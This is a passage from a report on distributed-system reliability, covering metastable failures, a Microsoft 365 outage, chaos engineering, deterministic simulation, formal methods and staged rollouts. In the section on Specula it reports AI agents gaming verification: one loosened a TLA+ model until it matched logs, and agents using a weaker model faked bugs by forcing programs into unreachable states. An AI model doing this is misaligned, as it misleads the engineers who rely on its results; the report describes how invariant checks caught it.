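Their argument that overload is not the essence of metastable failure rests mainly on an incident at a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers in a data centre kept swinging up and down. Bronson's definition requires permanent overload and very low goodput, so it does not obviously cover an oscillation. The dispute is partly about what "metastable" should mean, but it has practical consequences. An operator who watches only for high load could miss an oscillation, and one who only sheds load may leave the faulty cycle in place. The theory has so far been less useful for finding such cycles in advance. The researchers call their method a modest first step and acknowledge that the scale of production systems makes the faults hard to locate.

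### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 and 13 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not reach their mailboxes for much of a day. The failure also disrupted other Microsoft 365 services, including Teams (chat and meetings) and Defender (security). *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects news reports of the harm, including disruption to government systems in Japan and doctors being unable to send patients updates about changes to their medication.

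The defect dated from July, when Microsoft updated Windows on its network gateway servers, which carry users' connections to Exchange Online. The update caused lock contention in an internal Windows process, meaning that many threads were waiting for a lock that lets only one thread use some shared data at a time. Under heavy load, the contention used up a server's processor time and memory. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the problem was worse on machines with more processor cores, and that Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on machines with fewer. The update passed those tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, so its gradual release had not exposed the defect either.

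About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic switched automatically from another gateway to the one that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of that gateway's server capacity was also out of service. Microsoft attributed this loss to an unrelated problem the day before in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in its final report of 20 November (Microsoft, 2026). Then North American traffic reached its daily peak. According to the final report, this combination was within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

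When a server stopped responding, the system redirected its traffic to healthy servers. This is the usual safeguard against a broken machine, but here it spread the failure. With 14% of capacity missing, each remaining server carries about 16% more traffic than usual, and with half missing, it carries twice its usual load. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, according to the preliminary report reproduced in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Microsoft divides its network into partitions to contain such failures, but the report did not explain why they did not stop this one.

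Microsoft's public explanations changed as the outage went on. It first described a core process that was becoming overwhelmed. Later it blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade and a recent network change, and ruled out a cyberattack or AI agents as the cause. The July defect appeared in the preliminary report on 15 November. Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint could move to other network paths, but Exchange Online was too large to move.

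Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) shows the outage from outside, using traffic data that the monitoring company Kentik gathers from internet providers. Traffic fell first in Santiago and Chicago, at 17:33 and 17:34 UTC, and across most of the United States and Canada within eight minutes. London, Brazil and India followed by 17:52. An hour into the outage, Exchange traffic was down 84%. Responses from Microsoft settled about 73% below their expected level, while connection attempts peaked at 68% above theirs, as Outlook and phones kept retrying. If that peak had coincided with the loss of 80% of the servers, each remaining server would have faced more than eight times its usual number of attempts.

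Restarting the servers did not help, because the waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them again. Microsoft's automated recovery was not designed for a failure this broad. Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible for the platform, explained that rollback, feature flags and "flighting", Microsoft's name for staged release, could not fix the defect quickly because it was several months old. Such tools work best when engineers suspect a recent change and can return to the version before it. The engineers instead had to write a new update that restored the old Windows code path. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November and brought servers back in large batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe.

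The sources give different durations for the outage. According to the summary of Microsoft's final report in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, almost 24 hours. The traffic data shows a collapse at about 17:35 and the start of recovery at about 11:20, almost 18 hours later. Microsoft may have counted from the first users with problems to the last ones to recover, whereas total traffic shows only large changes.

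Infoblox classes the outage as a metastable failure, and the evidence for this is good but not perfect. Most locations stayed down after the American traffic peak passed and connection attempts eased overnight, so the collapse outlasted part of its trigger. But the July defect remained on the servers until engineers installed the fix. They also brought servers back in stages at around the same time, so the traffic data can't show whether either step alone would have ended the outage.

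### Countermeasures and their costs

A bounded queue prevents the server from accepting work that it can't finish in time, but it also turns away requests during short bursts. If 45 requests reach the example server at once, a queue of 150 holds them all and the server answers the last after 4.5 seconds, just within the timeout. A queue of 35 rejects about 10 of them needlessly. The right length also depends on the server's speed. If a fault halves that speed, a full queue of 35 takes 7 seconds to clear, and every answer is late again until the fault ends.

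A retry budget limits retries to a fixed fraction of new requests. With a budget of 10%, the clients in the example could never send more than 5.5 requests a second in total, well below the server's capacity, so a full queue would drain. But the budget also blocks some retries during small faults, when they are most useful. If a network problem briefly loses 30% of requests, clients can retry only a third of those, and the other users see an error that a retry would probably have prevented.

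With exponential backoff, a client waits longer before each successive retry, for example one second, then two, then four. This gives the server time to clear its queue, but users wait longer even when an immediate retry would have worked. Backoff eliminated the failure in the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, but backoff alone does not reduce the number of retries. If the server has still not recovered when the delayed attempts arrive, 5 new requests a second with six attempts each eventually add up to 30 a second. Handling new requests before retries avoids the extra delay, but the server must be able to tell the two apart, and the users who have already waited longest may wait even longer.

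Load shedding means refusing some requests immediately so that the server can complete the rest. In Alvaro's example, throttling from 9.5 requests a second to 8 turns away about 16% of requests while the server recovers, a small loss compared with a collapse in which almost nobody gets a useful answer. The operator has to decide whose requests to refuse. Refusing requests also takes the server some work, so enough of them can overwhelm it even if it rejects most. Clients may also retry refused requests.

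An operator can't rely on clients to limit their retries. Many of the retries in November came from mail programs on users' own computers and phones, which Microsoft could not reconfigure during the outage. Server-side limits don't depend on clients, but engineers must set them before the failure, usually without knowing exactly how close the system is to collapse. Huang and colleagues warn that people who misunderstand a metastable failure can make it worse and cause new ones by changing code or configuration.

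## Chaos engineering: experiments on live systems

Chaos engineering is the practice of causing small, controlled failures, usually on the live system, to test whether safeguards such as backup paths and retry limits will work in a real failure. The term comes from Netflix, which runs much of its software on thousands of virtual machines rented from AWS.

A chaos experiment needs a measure of normal service. Netflix uses the number of videos that users start per second. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes this number as so regular over the day that engineers notice when it is off. Before the experiment, engineers predict how a fault will affect the measure. They might predict, for example, that video starts will barely change if the service that stores each viewer's place in a video fails. They then inject that fault for one group of users and leave a control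 group alone, so that an unrelated change in traffic affects both groups. They also limit the blast radius, meaning the share of users the fault can reach, and decide in advance how much harm would make them stop the experiment.

An ordinary test checks a program's output against a specification, but no complete specification exists for hundreds of services working together. In one type of failure at Netflix, a cache stored a service's temporary error as a valid response and returned it to later callers. Tests of either program alone could easily miss this. Breaking components at random tests the whole system, but without a prediction and a control group, engineers can't be sure how to interpret a change in its metrics.

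### From Chaos Monkey to controlled experiments

Netflix started with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines in production. Netflix (2011) compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon to check that the spare has air and that you remember how to change a tyre. Ariel Tseitlin, a Netflix director, explained the procedure in ACM Queue in 2013. Every hour, the program looked up which services were running and randomly selected which machines to terminate. Teams could change the probability of termination or opt out. Netflix ran new tools of this kind in a test environment until engineers saw no harm to users, and then in production.

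Chaos Monkey tests a single prediction, that losing one machine doesn't matter. Its main effect was on software design. According to Basiri and colleagues, Netflix's engineers came to plan routinely for the loss of a machine. Netflix later built tools that delay messages between services, and ran exercises that simulate the loss of a whole data centre or region.

Its engineers then described the common method in an online statement, *Principles of Chaos Engineering*. It recommends measuring the system's output rather than its internal workings, injecting events that really occur, experimenting in production, repeating experiments automatically as the system changes, and keeping the harm small. It also calls for a control group, which Chaos Monkey lacked.

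### One experiment, step by step

Netflix's Chaos Automation Platform applies these principles. In an example from *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017), an early version diverted 0.3% of traffic and split it equally between the two groups. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment on the bookmarks service, which stores each viewer's place in a video.

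An engineer asks the platform to make calls to the bookmarks service fail for 1% of users. The calls come from a service named API, which has 180 servers in the example. The platform creates two small copies of API, each with two servers and the same software and settings as the original. At the entrance to Netflix's system, another program randomly assigns 1% of users to the control group and 1% to the experimental group, and labels their requests. The labels travel with the requests from service to service, much as trace identifiers do, and route each group to its own copy of API. For the experimental group, they also make every call to bookmarks return an error. The bookmarks service keeps running for everyone else.

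Netflix's usual monitoring data is about five minutes old, so the platform starts a separate job that reports successful and failed video starts in both groups every second. If the experimental group does much worse, the platform stops the experiment early. Otherwise it lets the experiment finish, removes the two copies and compares the groups statistically. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, and together they may affect at most 5% of a region's traffic. They may not run while Netflix is moving traffic out of a region that is having problems.

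These experiments revealed badly set timeouts and services that mattered more to users than their owners had intended. In one case, engineers added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. Each call occupied one of a limited pool of threads until it was answered or timed out, and the timeout was far longer than the call normally took. A pool of ten threads, the default size, can complete 500 calls a second if each takes 20 milliseconds, but only 11 if each takes 900. No threads were free for the remaining calls, so the calling program began giving substitute answers even when it might have got real ones. The engineers shortened the timeout to suit the size of the pool.

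Few teams used the platform voluntarily, because an experiment on live traffic is complicated to set up. So the central team built Monocle, a program that collects data on each service's dependencies, ranks the possible experiments and runs those it classifies as safe. It avoids injecting failures into anything that has no fallback, so the known weak points go untested. Team members also had to check each apparent weakness by hand, which Basiri and colleagues call time-consuming and tedious. Some inconsistent timeouts became obvious without an experiment, as soon as Monocle displayed the settings together.

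### Choosing combinations of faults

Monocle tests one dependency at a time, but the incidents in the STELLA workshop arose from several conditions at once. A system of 100 services has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples that could fail together. Running half-hour experiments one after another, 40 hours a week, would take more than a year for the pairs and about 39 years for the triples.

*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) describes lineage-driven fault injection, a way to avoid testing most combinations of faults. It starts from a successful result and works backwards to everything that contributed to it. A system tolerates faults because it has more than one way to reach the result, so a combination of faults can prevent the result only if it blocks all of them.

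Suppose a message is safe if either of two servers, A or B, stores it, and each server can receive it through either of two transmissions, 1 or 2. The message then has four routes to safety: A1, A2, B1 and B2. To lose it, the faults must hit at least one element of every route, which gives the formula

(A or 1) and (A or 2) and (B or 1) and (B or 2).

A standard solver for such formulas finds that the two smallest solutions are for both servers to fail or for both transmissions to fail. Engineers need to test only those two of the six possible pairs of faults, and none of the single faults.

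At Netflix, the system had to get the routes from traces, which show only the route a request took, not the alternatives. It found the alternatives by experiment. When a user opens the Netflix app, the request normally reads a list of videos from a cache. When the system made this cache fail, the request still succeeded because other services rebuilt the list. The system added these services to its model, and from then on made the cache fail only together with at least one of them. Each experiment therefore either exposed a weakness or ruled out further experiments. Some faults also disabled the error reports from users' devices, so the researchers treated missing reports as failures.

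Of the roughly 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of faults, just under 200 experiments covered those that the model identified for opening the app. They uncovered 11 critical failures that could have stopped people watching, several of which needed more than one fault. This is strong evidence that the method finds serious weaknesses with few experiments, though Alvaro and colleagues did not run random experiments at Netflix for comparison. The model may also miss combinations that matter. If the traces omit a service, as traces at Meta and Alibaba sometimes do, faults in that service can't be selected for testing, and this version of the method did not consider the order in which events happen.

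Engineers using the method must also decide what kind of fault to inject. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, suggest injecting only delays, and only where one service calls another. They argue that ordinary tests can cover error messages and corrupted replies, and conjecture that delays would expose most of the remaining bugs in fault handling. Their larger complaint is that chaos engineering depends on rare experts who keep their model of the system in their heads and can't keep up as the software changes.

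### Experiments designed or run by language models

Language models can take over some of the experts' work. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) presents ChaosEater, which automates the whole procedure for systems that run on Kubernetes, open-source software for managing programs across many machines. The model writes scripts that measure normal service, proposes a failure and schedules the experiment. An existing tool injects the faults. If any script reports a problem, the model edits the system's configuration and the experiment runs again, until all scripts pass.

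The researchers, from the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, tried ChaosEater on two systems with planted weaknesses. One was a web server set never to restart after a crash. ChaosEater corrected the setting in all five runs, each of which took about 11 minutes and cost about $0.21. The other was a demonstration shop with 29 configuration files, in which the front end had one copy and every other service had two. ChaosEater corrected this in four of five runs, each of which took about 25 minutes and cost about $0.84. An engineer could have spotted either weakness by reading the configuration, so the trial shows that a model can carry out the procedure but not that it can find unknown interactions. ChaosEater is restricted to development environments for security reasons.

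Uber has used a language model on a much larger scale, as Marcano, Mikowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution*. The model operates Uber's apps but doesn't design the experiments. It reads each screen and decides what to tap while another system makes less important services fail or time out. The tests check the prediction that a rider can still complete a trip. Without the model, engineers would need over 20,000 scripted tests to cover 61 tasks in 50 cities with 7 kinds of fault. Every test has a control run without faults, because Uber's apps and services change constantly and a test may fail for unrelated reasons.

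Since early 2024, the system has run more than 180,000 tests, many of them nightly repeats, and found 23 weaknesses that Uber's other tests had not found. Twelve could have stopped people from ordering trips or meals, or drivers from completing trips. In one case, a failure in a lowest-priority service disabled an important payment feature. A second tool, which also uses a language model, ranks the calls that might have caused a failure. It ranked the right call first half the time and in the top five 88% of the time, and Marcano and colleagues estimate that it cuts diagnosis from about three hours to ten minutes. Uber and NTT both used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so newer models would probably do better.

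### Whether the experiments reduce outages

The control groups at Netflix and the control runs at Uber make it fairly certain that the injected faults caused the harm engineers saw. These controls don't show that companies with chaos engineering programmes have fewer outages. That would require comparing outage rates between similar teams, or before and after a programme began, and neither company's papers make either comparison. The number of weaknesses found is a poor substitute, because some of the faults might never have occurred naturally.

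The remaining evidence is mostly testimony. Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey* notes that Netflix was not among the major sites that failed in a multi-day AWS outage. But Netflix had also built in a lot of redundancy, and one outage isn't enough to separate the effect of redundancy from that of testing. SiliconANGLE (2012) reports that a failure in the underlying cloud disrupted Netflix even though the company already simulated such failures. Unhealthy machines had failed to remove themselves from a load balancer's list, so traffic sent to them was lost.

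In *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues reviewed 50 articles by practitioners, 32 of them from the websites of vendors, who have an interest in presenting chaos engineering favourably. The case for chaos engineering therefore rests on how serious the weaknesses it finds are. Fixing them can reasonably be expected to prevent some outages, but nobody in these studies has measured how many.

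### Objections

Experiments on a live system can harm its users. Uber injects faults only into requests from test accounts, because a failed experiment could leave a rider stranded. Many practitioners are also cautious, and only 16 of the 50 articles that Fossati and colleagues reviewed discuss experimenting in production as a principle. Supporters reply that a test environment never has quite the same traffic or settings as the live system, and that testing on small groups and stopping experiments automatically limit the damage. AWS, for example, sells a fault injection service that can end an experiment when a chosen measurement crosses a threshold.

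These protections also make experiments less informative. If 0.1% of viewers use one brand of television and none of them can start a video, total video starts fall by only 0.1%, which is easily lost in normal variation. Error counts are more sensitive, but a single device that keeps failing can inflate them, so Netflix had to substantially raise the error level at which an experiment stops.

Small experiments are especially poor at revealing overload. Basiri and colleagues describe a service A that normally reaches service C through service B. When C is overloaded, B starts to fail, so A calls C directly, and the extra calls make the overload worse. An experiment on 0.15% of A's requests could show that A calls C, but would add too little traffic to make C collapse. By 2019 Netflix was extending its platform to load tests, which test for overload more directly.

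Another objection is that engineers inject only the faults they can imagine. In one experiment at Netflix, a service returned errors and the rest of the system kept working. An incident occurred later when none of the service's servers were listed in the directory that other programs use to find them, a failure the experiment had not covered. Few people would think to test the combination of conditions that led to the Microsoft outage of November 2026.

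One way to make injected faults more realistic is to copy them from past incidents. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) goes further and bases the injected errors on those that already occur in production. Both approaches favour failures that have happened before. Language models could suggest others, but these may not be realistic. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults generated by language models with faults generated by fixed rules, and cautions that a fault can be useful for testing without resembling those that remain in production.

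*Beyond Resilience* (2026) stresses that an experiment improves nothing if nobody repairs what it finds. Uber aims to fix within a day any bug that stops customers from ordering, but the median time to fix a weakness found by these experiments was 64 days. Teams put off these repairs because the weaknesses had not yet harmed any customers. A lasting repair could also require an engineer to review hundreds of calls between services that other teams owned. Even so, Uber had fixed 17 of the 23 weaknesses, and those found since February 2024 typically took less than 45 days to fix.

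## Deterministic simulation testing and formal models

In a chaos experiment, engineers choose which component fails but leave the order of events to chance. Some bugs depend on that order. Suppose two programs each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. Each program reads the counter, then writes back the value it read plus one. If one program finishes before the other reads, the counter ends at 2, but if both read before either writes, both write 1 and one addition is lost. Engineers call this a race condition. A race condition in the automation behind AWS's DynamoDB database set off a large outage in October 2025.

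Four of the six possible orders of these steps lose an addition. Ordinary tests will usually pass anyway, because each program runs for only microseconds and the two seldom overlap. Two longer programs, of 10 steps each, can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, and a third of the same length raises the number to about 5.6 trillion. A test on real machines tries only the orders that happen to occur. *Model-based Testing of Practical Distributed Systems in Actor Model* (2025) points out that when a stress test does fail, engineers may be unable to recreate the failure.

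### One thread and one seed

Deterministic simulation testing runs a whole distributed system inside one repeatable simulation. The method comes from the FoundationDB team, who wrote the simulator before the database, according to a passage quoted in *Is Something Bugging You* (2024).

The simulator runs the database's real code but replaces everything that connects it to the physical world. When the code sends a message, the simulator keeps it in memory and picks a delivery time. When the code writes to disk, the simulator stores the data itself and may lose or damage it. All the simulated servers share one thread, so only one step happens at a time and the simulator decides which comes next. The clock is a number that the simulator moves forward, so if nothing else is due for 30 seconds, a 30-second timeout expires without a real wait.

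The simulator makes every choice, such as which message to delay or which server to crash, using one random number generator. The generator starts from a number called the seed, so the seed and the version of the code determine the entire run. During the run, the simulator checks properties that should always hold. When a check fails, an engineer can replay the seed to reproduce the failure. A single reading of the real clock would make the run unrepeatable, so engineers can run some seeds twice to confirm that the results match.

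FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes running tens of thousands of simulations a night. In one test, transactions rearrange records that form a ring, and the ring breaks if two transactions interfere. The engineers competed to design the faults that exposed the hardest bugs. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", cuts off a random group of servers one by one over a few seconds, then reconnects them in a random order.

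FoundationDB's developers estimate that they have run the equivalent of a trillion CPU-hours of simulation. Simulated time passes only about ten times as fast as real time, so a literal trillion hours would have kept 1,000 processor cores busy for more than 11,000 years. Most of the figure must therefore be an allowance for faults being more intense in simulation than in real life, so the figure is a loose measure of how much testing the developers have done.

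### TigerBeetle, Antithesis and other users

TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, keeps identical copies of its data on several servers. Its engineers check safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, such as two servers giving different answers to the same request. They also check liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as a request getting an answer as long as most servers are running.

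TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) argues for checking these properties inside each server as well as from outside. Whenever a simulated server commits a request, the simulator compares the record with those on the other servers. Doing this for every request in production would use a lot of resources, so real servers compare records only periodically, and a server that finds a mismatch shuts itself down. Liveness also needs internal checks, because a majority of servers can keep answering requests while another is stuck. The simulator reports a failure if a server lacks a block of data that is intact anywhere else in the cluster.

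Random faults are a poor test of liveness because the simulator may happen to restart a stuck server and get it working again. TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023) explains that the engineers added a separate mode for this reason. By late 2024, they were running the simulator on 1,000 processor cores, according to TigerBeetle's *November in TigerLand* (2024).

Both databases were easy to simulate because their engineers had designed them for it. For software that was not designed for simulation, the company Antithesis sells a deterministic hypervisor, which runs the software in virtual machines and controls its timing. Customers still have to write tests that exercise their software. Jepsen, a tool that tests databases through their public interfaces, added support for running inside Antithesis in a December 2025 release (Jepsen, 2025). AWS has published its own simulation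 framework for Rust programs, turmoil.

### Checking every state of a design

Engineers can also look for timing bugs before they write any code. Since 2011, AWS engineers have described designs in TLA+, a mathematical language created by Leslie Lamport. A TLA+ specification lists the system's variables, their starting values and the steps that can change them. It also lists invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state the system can reach. A program called a model checker then checks the invariants in each of those states.

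The shared counter has only 12 reachable states if each program discards the value it read after writing. In one of them, both programs have finished and the counter is 1. The model checker would report this state and the shortest sequence of steps that leads to it: read, read, write, write.

A model checker can cover many possible orders of steps because many of them lead to the same state. Two independent processes of 10 steps each can run in 184,756 orders, but they have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions. Shared data multiplies the number of states, and each extra variable can multiply it again, so engineers leave out details and check a small version of the system, with perhaps three servers and two crashes.

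*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that model checking found three bugs in DynamoDB's system for copying data between servers. One of them could lose data and had escaped design reviews, code reviews and testing. The shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps. Amazon engineers have since written more than 100 TLA+ models, according to the talk *TLA+ at AWS*.

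Many AWS engineers found TLA+ hard to learn because it looks more like mathematics than programming. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes an alternative called P, in which engineers write a design as a set of state machines that exchange messages. The team behind the storage service S3 used P when it changed S3 so that a read always returns the latest completed write. Brooker and Desai credit P with removing several design bugs early, but they don't describe the bugs. The Aurora database team used models in P and TLA+ to show that it could safely commit some transactions in one and a half network round trips instead of two.

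### Samples of real code, or all of a model

A simulation runs real code but only samples its behaviour. If a bug appears in one run in a million, a million runs have a 63% chance of finding it and three million have a 95% chance. If the tests can never create the conditions that trigger a bug, no number of runs will find it. A model checker can cover every behaviour of a finite model, but the real code may do something the model doesn't allow. AWS built a tool called PObserve to find such discrepancies by checking logs from running systems against the P specification, but it can catch one only after the code has produced it.

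The methods therefore work best together. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on one of AWS's newer databases, describes how the team first checked the core protocols in TLA+ and P, then simulated the real code at every build, and finally injected faults into the deployed system under load to see whether it behaved as it had in simulation. The simulations concentrate on failures, because most bugs in such systems are in error-handling code. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study in which 92% of catastrophic failures resulted from mishandled non-fatal errors.

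Engineers use formal models partly to make a system easier to understand, whereas chaos engineering mainly tests whether it survives a fault. Slides by Amazon Web Services (2024) quote a team that used TLA+ to check its understanding of its own protocols, find errors and document the design, and that considered documentation "perhaps the most useful" of the three. Brooker and Desai add that writing a protocol down formally forces engineers to think about its structure, and that a checked design makes cautious engineers bolder. Simulators can also help engineers understand a system. TigerBeetle's engineers can write 30 to 40 lines of code to test what would happen in a particular situation, and get an answer within milliseconds.

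As with chaos engineering, the evidence for these benefits is mostly testimony from people who chose the methods. The methods also help engineers understand only part of a system, since a model of one database does not cover its interactions with other services.

### Bugs that both methods can miss

TigerBeetle's simulator missed a bug in a part of the database that its engineers had thought well tested. Kyle Kingsbury, whom the company hired to test the database with Jepsen, found a query that returned nothing when it should have returned a transfer made minutes earlier. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains why the simulator missed it. To find transfers that match two conditions, the database goes through two sorted lists, and when one list is ahead, it skips forward in the other. The bug was in the skipping code and could end the search too early. The simulator's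 test data linked the conditions so closely that the two lists always matched, so the database never had to skip. Once the engineers tested random queries on random data, the bug appeared easily.

The original test also checked little more than the number of results. Neither method can detect a violation of a property that nobody wrote down, and working out the right property can be hard. In the standard design for a replicated log, a committed entry is on permanent storage on most of the servers. The database MongoDB can be set to report an entry as committed while it is still only in memory. An engineer who checked MongoDB against the standard property would report this deliberate trade-off as a bug.

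Simulators can also produce false alarms. Sony and Ding (2026), in *Time Semantics and Liveness Artifacts in Adversarial Consensus Simulation*, simulated five servers that elect a new leader if they don't hear from the current one for too long. In one setup, every simulator step moved the clock forward, including each decision to delay a message, so a fault injector meant to control only messages also controlled time. Of 20 runs, 15 had an unnecessary election. When the clock moved once every five steps, no run with the same 20 seeds had one. Long enough delays to the leader's messages still caused an extra election, so slowing the clock had not simply hidden the problem.

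Assumptions about hardware are harder to check, because the simulator and the model are built on them. Aurora DSQL relies on clocks that are accurate to within known bounds. If a clock drifts further, a user may read data that is missing a committed change. A model can't show that the clocks in a data centre stay within those bounds, so AWS monitors the clocks across its fleet.

Dependencies outside the simulation cause similar problems. A simulator that replaces the operating system and runs everything in one thread would not have reproduced the Windows lock contention behind the Microsoft outage of November 2026. Extending a simulation to thousands of services would require either deterministic code from every team or a stand-in for each service. A stand-in includes only the behaviour its author knew about, so most dark debt would stay hidden.

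Simulated time also does not show how fast the code will run, so FoundationDB tests performance separately every night on a real cluster. Brooker and Desai acknowledge that metastable failures do not fit neatly into the categories of safety and liveness. AWS studies these failures by simulating queues and delays, as in the overload models described earlier, but Brooker and Desai consider the available tools immature.

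### Models written by AI

Brooker and Desai expected language models to make formal methods easier to adopt, and there is now good evidence that they can. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write TLA+ models of existing software. Some of these researchers had previously spent months writing such models by hand.

The agents read the code, its documentation and old bug reports, then write the invariants and the model. They add logging to the real program, run it and check that the model allows every recorded step. An agent can pass this check by loosening the model until it allows almost anything. In one case, an agent made the model match a log by letting a server overwrite its records unconditionally. Specula therefore also checks the model against the invariants, which exposed this mistake because the loosened model could erase committed data.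 When the finished model violates an invariant, the agents try to reproduce the problem in the real code.

Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new. The researchers reported 89 to the developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One bug was a deadlock that had been in a library of the GCC compiler for at least five years. The median check took 3.7 hours and cost $57. On five of the systems, Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 found 62 bugs, while the same model with only the standard TLA+ tools found 3.

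The results depend heavily on the language model. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found 10 of the 62 bugs, and in six cases the agent faked a bug by forcing the running program into a state it could not otherwise reach. Opus 4.8 did not do this, but the agents still had to repair the TLA+ model of every one of the 48 systems. Cheng and colleagues do not guarantee that the models or invariants are complete. Fewer than 1% of the invariants concern liveness, and the largest system had 95,000 lines of code, so the study provides little evidence about whole clouds.

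There is much less evidence that AI-written code has made these methods more common. Cheng and colleagues mention that several companies use Specula but give no figures. An engineer who lets agents write the specification misses some of the understanding that AWS's engineers gained by writing their own. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) mentions that Gregory Terzian took the opposite approach, giving language models finished TLA+ specifications to guide them in writing Rust code. This leaves people with a precise statement of the design even if they never read the code.

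## Canary releases, staged rollouts and feature flags

All the tests and simulations that engineers run before a release can still miss faults. Brooker (2022) points out that production is always stranger than the tests. Adding a new component can also change how an entire existing system behaves. Operators therefore release changes in ways that limit the damage from undetected faults.

In a canary release, engineers first release a change to a small share of machines or users and compare them with the rest. This limits how many people a fault can reach. A staged rollout then extends the change in steps, with a wait after each one, which limits how quickly a fault can reach more people. A rollback returns the system to its previous version or configuration, and its speed determines how long the harm lasts.

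A feature flag is a switch that turns a code path on or off without installing new software. Engineers can install code with the flag off, turn it on for a few users, and turn it off if something goes wrong. As AWS notes in its guidance to customers, this means they don't need to roll back the software. But changing a flag also changes the live system, and can itself cause an outage.

### One change in Amazon's pipeline

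Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, described a typical release pipeline in a 2020 article that AWS (2021) later submitted to the US standards agency NIST. Suppose a developer changes a few lines of one service. A colleague reviews the code and checks that the team's alarms will cover the change and that it can be undone. Nobody has to approve it after that. The pipeline builds the software, tests it in several environments that customers don't use, and then releases it in waves. Liguori's example has five:

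| Wave | Regions | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One with few requests | 12 hours |
| 2 | One with many requests | 2 to 4 hours |
| 3 | Three | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | Up to twelve | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | The rest | 2 to 4 hours |

The pipeline starts with a quiet region so that a bad change harms few customers, then moves to a busy one so that customers are likely to use every part of the new code. Within a region, the pipeline updates one availability zone, or a smaller division, at a time. Each wave begins with "one box", such as a single virtual machine, which handles at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone. After at least an hour, the pipeline moves on to the other machines, typically replacing no more than a third at once so that the rest can carry the load.

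The minimum waits add up to about a day. But a typical release takes four or five business days, because there are further waits for individual regions and zones, and releases cannot start at night, at weekends or on holidays. This ban means engineers are at work if a rollback goes wrong. However, changes pile up while no release can start, and a larger batch is more likely to contain a fault.

Usually nobody watches the release. If errors, delays or machine load cross a threshold, an alarm makes the pipeline reinstall the previous version, often before the on-call engineer starts investigating. The one box has its own alarm because its failures barely affect the totals. If it handles 10% of requests and fails 5% of them, the error rate of the whole service rises by only half a percentage point. A change to one service can also harm another, so a serious alarm on any of a team's services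 rolls back all the team's current releases in that region. This may undo harmless releases, but engineers don't have to find the faulty one before the rollback starts.

Rollback works only if the old version can still read data the new version has written. AWS checks for this by running the two versions side by side in a test environment.

### Microsoft's Gandalf

Alarms on one team's services can miss a fault that is minor in each place but serious across the fleet. They can also lead engineers to blame a harmless release for a fault that has another cause. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to address both problems in its cloud, Azure. Azure updates pass through a test stage, a canary and a pilot before reaching a lightly used region, a busier one and then the remaining regions in two halves. More than 300 rollouts took place every day, and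 about 45% of clusters received more than one a day. Hardware also fails at random. After one operating system update, engineers saw faults on more than 200 clusters, but the cause was defective firmware and the faults had begun before the update.

Gandalf collects failure reports and performance data from all over Azure. When it detects something unusual, it looks for rollouts that match the faults in time and place, and ranks them by how likely they are to be the cause. A statistical classifier then decides whether the harm is large enough to justify stopping the most likely one. One part of Gandalf compares the hour before each deployment with the hour after it, when most catastrophic faults appear. A slower part analyses 30 days of data, because some faults appear only after customers take particular actions. Gandalf detected one such fault more than 32 hours after deployment. A 30-day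 window would have been too short for the Windows defect described earlier, which lay dormant for more than three months before the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026.

Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in data plane updates at an early stage. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 92.4%. If the 155 failures were the correct alarms, there were about 13 false ones. Li and colleagues report 100% recall, meaning that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Recall normally means the share of all bad rollouts that a system catches, but under their definition, smaller faults that Gandalf missed don't lower the figure.

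For the control plane, Gandalf's reported precision was 94.9% and its recall 99.8%, with two false alarms and two missed faults in more than 1,200 regional deployments. These figures are inconsistent under the usual definitions, assuming they cover the same deployments. Two false alarms at that precision imply about 39 alarms, 37 of them correct. With two missed faults, recall would then be 37 out of 39, or about 95%. The researchers may have calculated 99.8% as the share of all deployments without a missed fault. Two misses in more than 1,200 deployments is still a good record, but Gandalf was the last of four safeguards, and these figures don't show how many outages the other three would have prevented without it.

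### How many requests a canary needs

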